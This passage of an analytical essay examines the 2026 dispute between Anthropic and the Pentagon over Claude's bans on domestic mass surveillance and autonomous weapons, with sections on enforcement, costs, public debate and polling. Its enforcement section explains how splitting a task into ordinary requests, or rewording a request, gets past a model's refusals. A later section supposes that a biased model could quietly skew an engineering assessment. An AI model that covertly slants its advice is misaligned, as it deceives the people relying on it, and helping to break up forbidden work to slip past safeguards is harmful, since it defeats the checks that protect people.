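An AI supplier can hold a customer to its terms mainly by writing limits into the contract, training the model to refuse, or monitoring what people do with it. All three are less effective on a classified network, where the supplier's staff usually cannot see that activity.

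| Method | What it can detect | Who finds out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Nothing by themselves | The supplier, if somebody reports a breach | Anything nobody reports |
| Model training | A request that looks forbidden from its own text | The user, who gets a refusal | A large task divided into ordinary requests |
| Monitoring | Suspicious requests and patterns across many of them | Whoever can read the results | Anything that happens outside the model |

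If a Pentagon unit wanted to compile political profiles of 50,000 people in an American city, Anthropic's contract would forbid it, but the unit could carry on until somebody told the company.

Training might help if an analyst typed the whole plan into Claude. But a program like Palantir's would probably divide the work so that Claude saw only one file at a time, with an instruction to summarize the person's movements and posts. The same request would be proper if the person were a suspected spy, and Claude would have no way to check whether they were. If Claude refused, Anthropic would not hear about it, and the analyst could reword the request or switch to another company's model.

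A monitor is the best of the three at identifying mass surveillance because it could detect 50,000 similar requests. But only the government can read the results of Claude Gov's monitor, so the government would have to identify its own surveillance. OpenAI would have a better chance of noticing, if its controls work as it describes.

None of the methods works well for autonomous weapons. A model that recommends a target has no information about whether an officer will review the recommendation or software will pass it directly to a drone. Only the military's records would show that. An inspector general or a congressional committee could demand them, but a supplier cannot.

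Stronger enforcement would also strengthen the Pentagon's objection. In February a senior administration official told Axios that the two bans left a considerable gray area, and that the military could not have Claude "unexpectedly block certain applications" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). A monitor that could stop a forbidden search could also stop a lawful one by mistake, perhaps during an attack. The appeals court in Washington later counted Claude's refusals against Anthropic. Weak enforcement was therefore one reason a military customer could tolerate the company's terms.

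A ban that nobody can monitor still has some value, because Pentagon lawyers read contracts before they approve a program, and an official who thinks a program is wrong can point to the clause. These checks work best on people who want to follow the rules, and would do little against officials who had decided to conceal the program.

The weakness matters beyond Anthropic. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) cites Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, as saying that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, in place of laws and regulations. But a supplier cannot search an office or question officials under oath to find out whether the Pentagon is following those rules.

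The published accounts of Claude in Iran and Mythos at the NSA describe intelligence on foreign targets, military operations and the search for software flaws. None of them describes the mass surveillance of Americans that Amodei refused, whether with Claude or another company's model. Amodei also said in February that, as far as Anthropic knew, nobody had run into either of its limits, so the refusal was a precaution rather than a response to a known abuse. All this is weak evidence that such surveillance has not happened, because the work would be classified and the supplier would probably not be told.

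### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The Pentagon ended its agreement with Anthropic, which had been worth up to $200 million over two years, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*. Anthropic told the courts it might lose billions of dollars, far more than the agreement was worth.

The larger figure depended on how many private companies obeyed Hegseth's contractor ban. The Jerusalem Post reported in early March that Anthropic's investors were rushing to limit the damage. Lin ordered the ban suspended about a month after Hegseth announced it.

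Anthropic's revenue still grew, as the government pointed out in court, but that does not show what the company would have earned without the dispute. Publicity may have brought in customers, since Claude was an obvious alternative for people who boycotted ChatGPT. The start-ups that stopped using Claude for defense work are a clearer loss, because they have little reason to come back under the surviving designation.

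By October, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus warned that the government's actions and attitudes toward it could cause lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). That report appeared a week after the Washington court upheld the ban on military contracts. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

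Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company's prospectus listed the Pentagon dispute and Amodei's reputation as risks, alongside the possibility that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so listing a risk does not mean the company expects it to happen.

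## Should a company be able to refuse its own government?

The courts ruled on how the Pentagon treated Anthropic, but neither court decided whether a company should limit what its own government does with AI. The Pentagon's supporters argue that elected leaders should make that decision, because voters can't remove a chief executive. Anthropic's supporters argue that nobody has to sell the government a product for every purpose. Some of the best-informed people in the debate hold both views.

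### Elected officials and executives

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, is the best-known advocate of the democratic argument. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that decisions about military technology should be "in the hands of the people". He said that a defense company that is stricter than the law requires in choosing its customers wants a "corporatocracy" in which executives control foreign policy.

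Luckey also thinks that harmless-looking contract terms give suppliers more power than they seem to. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who defends Anthropic, explains the point fairly. If a contract forbids the military to target innocent civilians, somebody has to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting, and the supplier gets a say in both. The word "mass" in Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance raises the same problem.

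Wiblin replies that Luckey uses "democracy" to mean two different things. Elected officials should control the armed forces, but that does not mean private citizens must work on whatever those officials want. Luckey gives the example of following the government's decisions about whom he can sell to. But a law against selling drones to China still leaves Anduril free to sell no drones at all, while an order to supply them would take that choice away.

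American law allows such orders in some cases. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic but never did. If he had, he could at least have said that Congress gave him the power, and a court could have decided whether the act covered AI models.

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, shares the worry about corporatocracy but points out that Congress was absent from the whole dispute (Gruber, 2026). Congress had not voted on whether the Pentagon may use AI to profile Americans from purchased data, so Amodei was refusing a request from an executive department rather than a decision by elected legislators.

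Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, bases his argument on power more than on democracy. Amodei has compared advances in AI to nuclear weapons, and Thompson reasons that no government would let a private company control something like that. Anthropic therefore had to accept a subordinate position or expect the state to try to destroy it. Wiblin answers that this argument may predict how governments behave, but it doesn't justify their behavior. He adds that a government that feared this would have regulated the whole industry. The Pentagon instead punished one company and gave its competitors access to classified networks, so Thompson's theory explains little of what happened.

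In an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), the economist Russ Roberts put a better version of the nuclear comparison to Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House. Roberts argued that if a company sold the government a warhead, nobody would let it withhold the weapon because it disapproved of the war. Ball thought AI was a poor match for nuclear weapons but accepted the point about contracts. He imagined a supplier that allowed its models to be used only in wars Congress had declared. Such a restriction would amount to foreign policy, and it is hard to say exactly where a supplier goes too far between an ordinary software license and a clause like that.

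Luckey himself weakened the case against Anthropic's terms. In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), he said somebody more tactful could probably have negotiated "something equivalent to those policies." If more tact would have made the limits acceptable, the limits themselves were not much of a threat to democracy.

### Limits in the middle of an operation

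Officers have a more practical objection. After hearing Emil Michael's account of the talks, CDR Salamander wrote that the break had become "unavoidable" from a military point of view. He complained of "stupid restrictions" that start with academics and end up constraining military missions. Anthropic's limits reminded him of Kabul, where he had to plan around the conditions that allied countries had put on their troops.

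The comparison also helps Anthropic. The allies were entitled to set conditions, and the coalition accepted their troops because restricted help was better than none. Commanders who found the conditions intolerable could ask for other troops, but they did not treat the countries that set them as enemies.

Some officials made the more alarming claim that Anthropic had threatened to withdraw Claude during an operation. Ball told Roberts that he doubted this because it did not sound like something a company would say to the government. Wiblin says the contract did not let Anthropic cut the military off suddenly, and that the Pentagon later accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI. The government's lawyers eventually conceded in court that real-time access was not their true concern. The remaining concern is the burden on planners, which is real but much smaller, and the Pentagon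 could avoid it by choosing a supplier with fewer conditions.

### Values inside the model

Michael's argument about bias would apply even if Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's contract. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, quotes him as saying that Boeing could use Claude to design commercial jets but not fighter jets, because he did not trust the output of a model whose makers were "so wedded to their own policy preferences".

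Michael did not explain how the bias would get into a fighter, but one can imagine an engineer asking Claude to compare a design in which the pilot approves every shot with one in which the aircraft can fire by itself. If training has biased Claude against autonomous weapons, it might exaggerate the autonomous design's faults and present the result as an ordinary engineering assessment. The engineer would see no refusal, and nobody would have broken a contract.

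In The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026), Ezra Klein raised a broader version of this question with Ball. Klein said a company that believes in liberal democracy might train a model that works against an administration it sees as undemocratic. He added that a Democratic president in 2029 could have the same fear about Grok, which Elon Musk's company has tried to make less "woke". Ball thought the problem was real, though nobody knows how large it is. He said the government can't solve it by telling a model to assume that every official order is lawful, because models don't follow such simple rules reliably and often perform worse when trained on them.

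Michael's argument has a weak point: he applied it to only one company. He gave no example of a design that Claude had distorted. Other models have shown plainer signs of bias. Ball and Klein recalled a period when Grok, which the Pentagon uses, brought up "white genocide" in reply to ordinary questions. If a model's values can spoil the design of a fighter jet, the Pentagon needs to check every model's advice against other models and human engineers. Anthropic at least publishes the document setting out Claude's values, so testers know which biases to look for.

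The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and other free-speech groups told Judge Lin that Anthropic's choices about Claude's output are "expressive", so forcing Claude to express ideas Anthropic rejects would be compelled speech (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon*). Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, bases a further free-speech argument on *303 Creative v. Elenis*, the 2023 case in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples.

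The compelled-speech argument fits Hegseth's threat to make Anthropic build a special version of Claude. It fits the contract demand less well, since letting a customer use an existing model for more purposes doesn't obviously make the company say anything. The argument also supports Michael's position somewhat, because the more Claude's answers express Anthropic's opinions, the better the Pentagon's reason for keeping them out of weapons design. But the Pentagon can decline to buy Claude without having the right to make Anthropic change it.

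### Why a supplier might refuse

Ball told Roberts that procurement experts consider "all lawful use" an abnormal term. A contract for a missile does not contain it, and the government often buys software with usage restrictions. A customer who dislikes the restrictions can buy something else. Ball also gave the best objection to his own argument, that competition is irrelevant if private parties should not make public policy through contracts at all. He thought a ban on autonomous weapons felt more like public policy than a contract term. But the Pentagon had already agreed to that ban twice, under Biden and under Trump.

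Another argument for letting a company refuse is that it knows where its product fails. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Project Maven, called Anthropic's red lines "reasonable" in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted. He said large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", least of all in fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI told the court much the same in a brief they filed in a personal capacity. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, counted more than 30 signers on March 10, and Lima-Strong and Hendrix counted nearly 50 two weeks later. The signers work for Anthropic's competitors, so they had no commercial reason to help it.

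However, AI companies are imperfect judges of their own products' limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) reports that some experts were frustrated that years of industry marketing had persuaded the government to use AI for high-stakes tasks. Anthropic took part in that marketing. It also can't see how Claude performs on classified networks, so after a year of use the Pentagon may know more than Anthropic does about how the model behaves in a war. An argument based on Claude's limits also doesn't support the ban on surveillance, where the fear is that Claude would work too well.

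The case for the surveillance ban is that it protects the democracy Luckey appeals to. Voters can remove a government only if they can organize against it, and a government with a file on every opponent could make that dangerous. Wiblin thinks a far-sighted defense secretary might welcome such a limit because it would also bind a less scrupulous successor. Newsday reported that Microsoft, a large military contractor, told the court that American AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or "start a war without human control". A group of Catholic theologians wrote that such boundaries show "caution, not defiance".

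A company's promise is weak protection, though, because the company can change its mind. In *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that we should expect the Pentagon to seek every legal advantage and companies to do what impresses their customers. They say the public should ban by law any military use it finds unacceptable, and they want stronger legal protection for companies that refuse unsafe uses. That protection would matter even if Congress passed the surveillance bills now before it, because Congress can't foresee every use.

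### The charge of selective virtue

Amodei has said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. In *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Scott Rutter, a retired lieutenant colonel who commanded an infantry task force in the invasion of Iraq, argues that a company that warns of such harm and still sells the technology as fast as it can has no moral authority to tell the military where the harm must stop.

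Rutter finds the same inconsistency in Anthropic's approach to war. The company's models supported a campaign in Iran that struck more than 1,700 targets in its first 72 hours, and the company objected only to autonomous targeting and domestic spying. He calls this "risk management dressed as moral philosophy".

Rutter may well be right that Amodei is too relaxed about unemployment, but that does not make Amodei wrong about surveillance, and Rutter himself calls Anthropic's concerns about both red lines "legitimate". If Anthropic stopped selling Claude to businesses, their workers would probably lose their jobs to another company's model. The same is true of military work, as Rutter points out, since OpenAI made its deal within hours. The cases differ because a company can decline to take part in something it considers wrong even when another company will do it, and Anthropic has never claimed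 that replacing office workers is wrong in that way.

Rutter is more persuasive on what he calls "regulation by contract". He thinks it is dangerous for a procurement officer and a company to settle the rules of war between them. He proposes a standing panel of AI companies, military leaders, members of Congress, lawyers, civil-liberties advocates and allied representatives. The panel would set binding standards for human control of lethal force and for domestic surveillance. He doesn't explain who would give it that power, and it could bind the Pentagon only if Congress passed a law.

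Some critics reject Anthropic's whole relationship with the Pentagon. Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and two other groups filed a brief supporting neither side. They argued that the military's use of Claude is already illegal because it leaves people too little time to judge whether a target is lawful, and they accused Anthropic and the Pentagon of jointly committing war crimes in Iran. Their criticism goes further than Robert Wright's in Nonzero, where he warned antiwar readers against making Amodei a hero.

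### Cancel the contract, but spare the company

Ball agrees with the Pentagon about the contract and with Anthropic about the punishment. He was the main drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan, and he was still in government when the Pentagon signed its agreement with Anthropic in 2025, though he had no part in it. He told Klein that it is up to political leaders, not Amodei, to judge when autonomous weapons are "ready for prime time", and that they may refuse usage restrictions on principle.

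But when one side dislikes a contract, the usual remedy is to end it. "The solution to that problem is to cancel the contract," Ball told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He called the campaign against Anthropic a whole new level of escalation.

The two halves of this position are consistent because one is about the terms on which the Pentagon buys AI, and the other is about what it may do to a company that rejects those terms. A city can refuse to hire a builder who won't work on Sundays, but that doesn't give it the right to order all its other contractors to stop dealing with him, or to put him on a list of suspected saboteurs. Someone can therefore think Anthropic's two exceptions were presumptuous, or even dangerous, and still reject the designation.

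For several reasons, Ball thought the punishment was worse than the original problem. The government was telling companies that it would try to destroy them if they did not accept its terms, which he regarded as an attack on private property. Building AI takes enormous amounts of capital, and investors are less likely to provide it if an argument with an official can ruin a company. Foreign customers also trust American technology partly because they see companies like Microsoft as separate from the U.S. government, and they trust Chinese companies less because they assume the Chinese military can use them.

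Ball thinks AI makes the matter more serious because training a model means giving it a moral outlook. A government may distrust that outlook and keep the model out of its systems. But he told Klein that it "is fascism" for a government to say that a company has no right to exist unless its model has the approved values.

Most of Anthropic's supporters in court also criticized the punishment without arguing that the Pentagon had to keep buying Claude. Nearly two dozen former senior officers and officials, including several former secretaries of the Navy and Air Force, called the designation "retribution against a private company". The Google and OpenAI employees wrote that the Pentagon could have canceled the contract and found another supplier. Another group of former defense and intelligence officials asked Congress to investigate, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group whose vice president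 was among them. Opinion in defense circles is less divided than it looks, because CDR Salamander's complaint about operational limits and the former officials' complaint about retaliation can both be right. Luckey is one of the few who thought the Pentagon had been too gentle.

Ball told Klein it was "totally reasonable" for the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its contractors' work, because otherwise the Pentagon would still depend on Claude through Palantir. The surviving designation does nearly the same thing. But he also told Roberts that even such a narrow ban on Windows in the early 1990s might have stopped Microsoft from becoming a world leader. He seems to accept much of the narrow ban's effect and to object mainly to the threats that came with it and to its label, which treats an American company like a foreign enemy.

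Ball also criticizes Anthropic. He said that if the two limits mattered so much, the company should have told the government in 2024 that it would sell nothing for classified use until Congress had written them into law. Klein objected that someone less careful, perhaps Musk, would have taken the work. Ball replied that for about two years no other company wanted it. He admits that waiting would have denied the military a useful tool, but it would also have kept Anthropic from having to choose between its principles and a customer that already depended on it.

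### Project Maven in 2018

The Pentagon had lost an AI supplier over ethics before. Google was a contractor on Project Maven, which began in 2017 and used AI to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Several thousand employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. The Pentagon gave the work to other companies and did not sanction Google.

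Shanahan, who was in charge of Maven during the Google dispute and sided with the Pentagon then, wrote that he was more sympathetic to Anthropic than he had been to Google. One likely reason is that Google left the project altogether, while Anthropic wanted to keep supplying almost everything the Pentagon asked for.

The Pentagon's need was different too. In 2018 Maven was a young project, and Google gave the Pentagon months of notice before leaving. By 2026 Claude was part of working systems, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had confirmed Claude's importance in preparing the strikes on Iran.

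A supplier that a customer already relies on has duties that a bidder does not, just as a surgeon may decline a patient but may not walk out halfway through the operation. Anthropic would have deserved the Pentagon's anger if it had switched Claude off during a war, or threatened to do so to extract new concessions. Instead, it kept to limits in the original terms, offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, and left Claude running. Axios reported that in mid-March the Pentagon was still using Claude within those terms, and was offering senior leaders more than the planned six months to replace it if they needed the time.

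The dependence also gave Anthropic bargaining power it lacked in 2024, and the Pentagon was right to dislike that. But the Pentagon knew about the two bans when it built Claude into its systems. It could have insisted on different terms then, or paid for a second supplier sooner than it did.

### Amodei's own standard

Amodei told the Financial Times that a model as powerful as Mythos was too dangerous for any company or government to control alone. He had already told Klein in 2024 that it was "undemocratic" for private companies to end up with so much power, though he thought the arrangement was acceptable at that stage.

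Anthropic's conduct in the dispute partly meets this standard. It asked for two exceptions and left other military decisions to the Pentagon. When the government punished Anthropic, the company went to court. Amodei has also repeatedly asked Congress to legislate on surveillance, so Rutter is wrong to claim that he calls for government action on jobs but not on military AI. Amodei has said that "in the long run" this is Congress's job. Ball warned that people in Washington would take that phrase to mean ten or fifteen years, when Amodei probably meant one or two.

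In other respects Anthropic has acted alone. It wrote the two red lines without approval from any legislature or independent body, and it writes the constitution that shapes Claude's values. It chose which organizations first received Mythos and did not name most of them. Discussions with the White House brought the government into decisions about Mythos, but private negotiation between two powerful parties is not much closer to public control.

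Commercial pressure makes the standard harder to keep. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* argues that Anthropic's ideals conflict with its pursuit of growth, and predicts that growth will usually win. The refusal is evidence against that prediction, since Anthropic risked substantial business. But the company also benefited, as downloads of Claude's phone app exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time in the days after the break. A better test would be a case where keeping a promise lost the company customers without winning it admirers.

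### What Americans thought

Several organizations polled Americans while the dispute was in the news. The earliest poll was for ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington. For ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), the firm Morning Consult interviewed people two days before Hegseth's deadline. YouGov (2026) asked about the dispute in its regular poll for The Economist. The polling firm Change Research published *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports a survey that the advocacy group Demand Progress commissioned from Data for Progress.

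| Poll | Sample and date (2026) | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 1,976 adults, February 25 | May AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or must they give the military full access? | 53% may restrict; 29% full access |
| YouGov | 1,563 adult citizens, March 6–9 | Should AI companies be able to restrict military use, or should the military use the tools any way it wants? | 44% companies; 25% military |
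| Change Research | 1,541 registered voters, March 8–12 | What should happen if a company objects to certain military uses? | 42% company decides; 23% compromise; 17% military may use it |
| Change Research | The same | Do you side with Anthropic or with Hegseth? | 47% Anthropic; 31% Hegseth |
| Demand Progress | 1,251 likely voters, March 6–8 | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% no |

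In every poll, more people sided with the companies than with the government, but the size of the lead depended on the question. The companies had majority support when ITIF named surveillance and autonomous weapons, which most people dislike, but not when YouGov asked about restrictions in general. Change Research told people that Anthropic's rules were meant "to prevent misuse", which may have helped the company, although the poll also described Hegseth's view that AI companies have a duty to support national defense.

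The party differences are much larger. In YouGov's poll, Democrats favored the companies by 64 percent to 10, and Republicans favored the military by 47 to 24. Change Research found Republicans siding with Hegseth by 62 percent to 14, although it wrote that support for Anthropic held across party lines. Voters from military families leaned toward Anthropic, by 44 percent to 35. In the ITIF poll, taken before Trump denounced the company, 43 percent of Republicans said companies should be allowed to restrict their technology. Republicans may have reacted more to the names of Trump's defense secretary and a company he had attacked than to the principle, but the polls' questions differ too much to be sure.

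Wiblin cites the YouGov poll against Luckey and asks whether it is democratic to deny people the limits they want. The poll undermines the claim that Anthropic was defying the public, but it does not give a company authority to act for the public. Opinion was also still unsettled. More than half of the respondents in ITIF's survey had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and only 12 percent had heard a lot. Of those who knew about it, 50 percent called penalizing Anthropic government overreach and 35 percent called it necessary for national security.

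People can also want a limit without wanting a company to set it. In the same poll, 79 percent said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force, with no difference between the parties. A Morning Consult survey of 2,200 adults that ARI released in March found that about three quarters supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. But when ITIF asked whom people trusted most with decisions about AI, only 14 percent chose AI companies, the same share as the military. An independent scientific or ethics board was the most trusted, at 22 percent, and a quarter of respondents were not sure.
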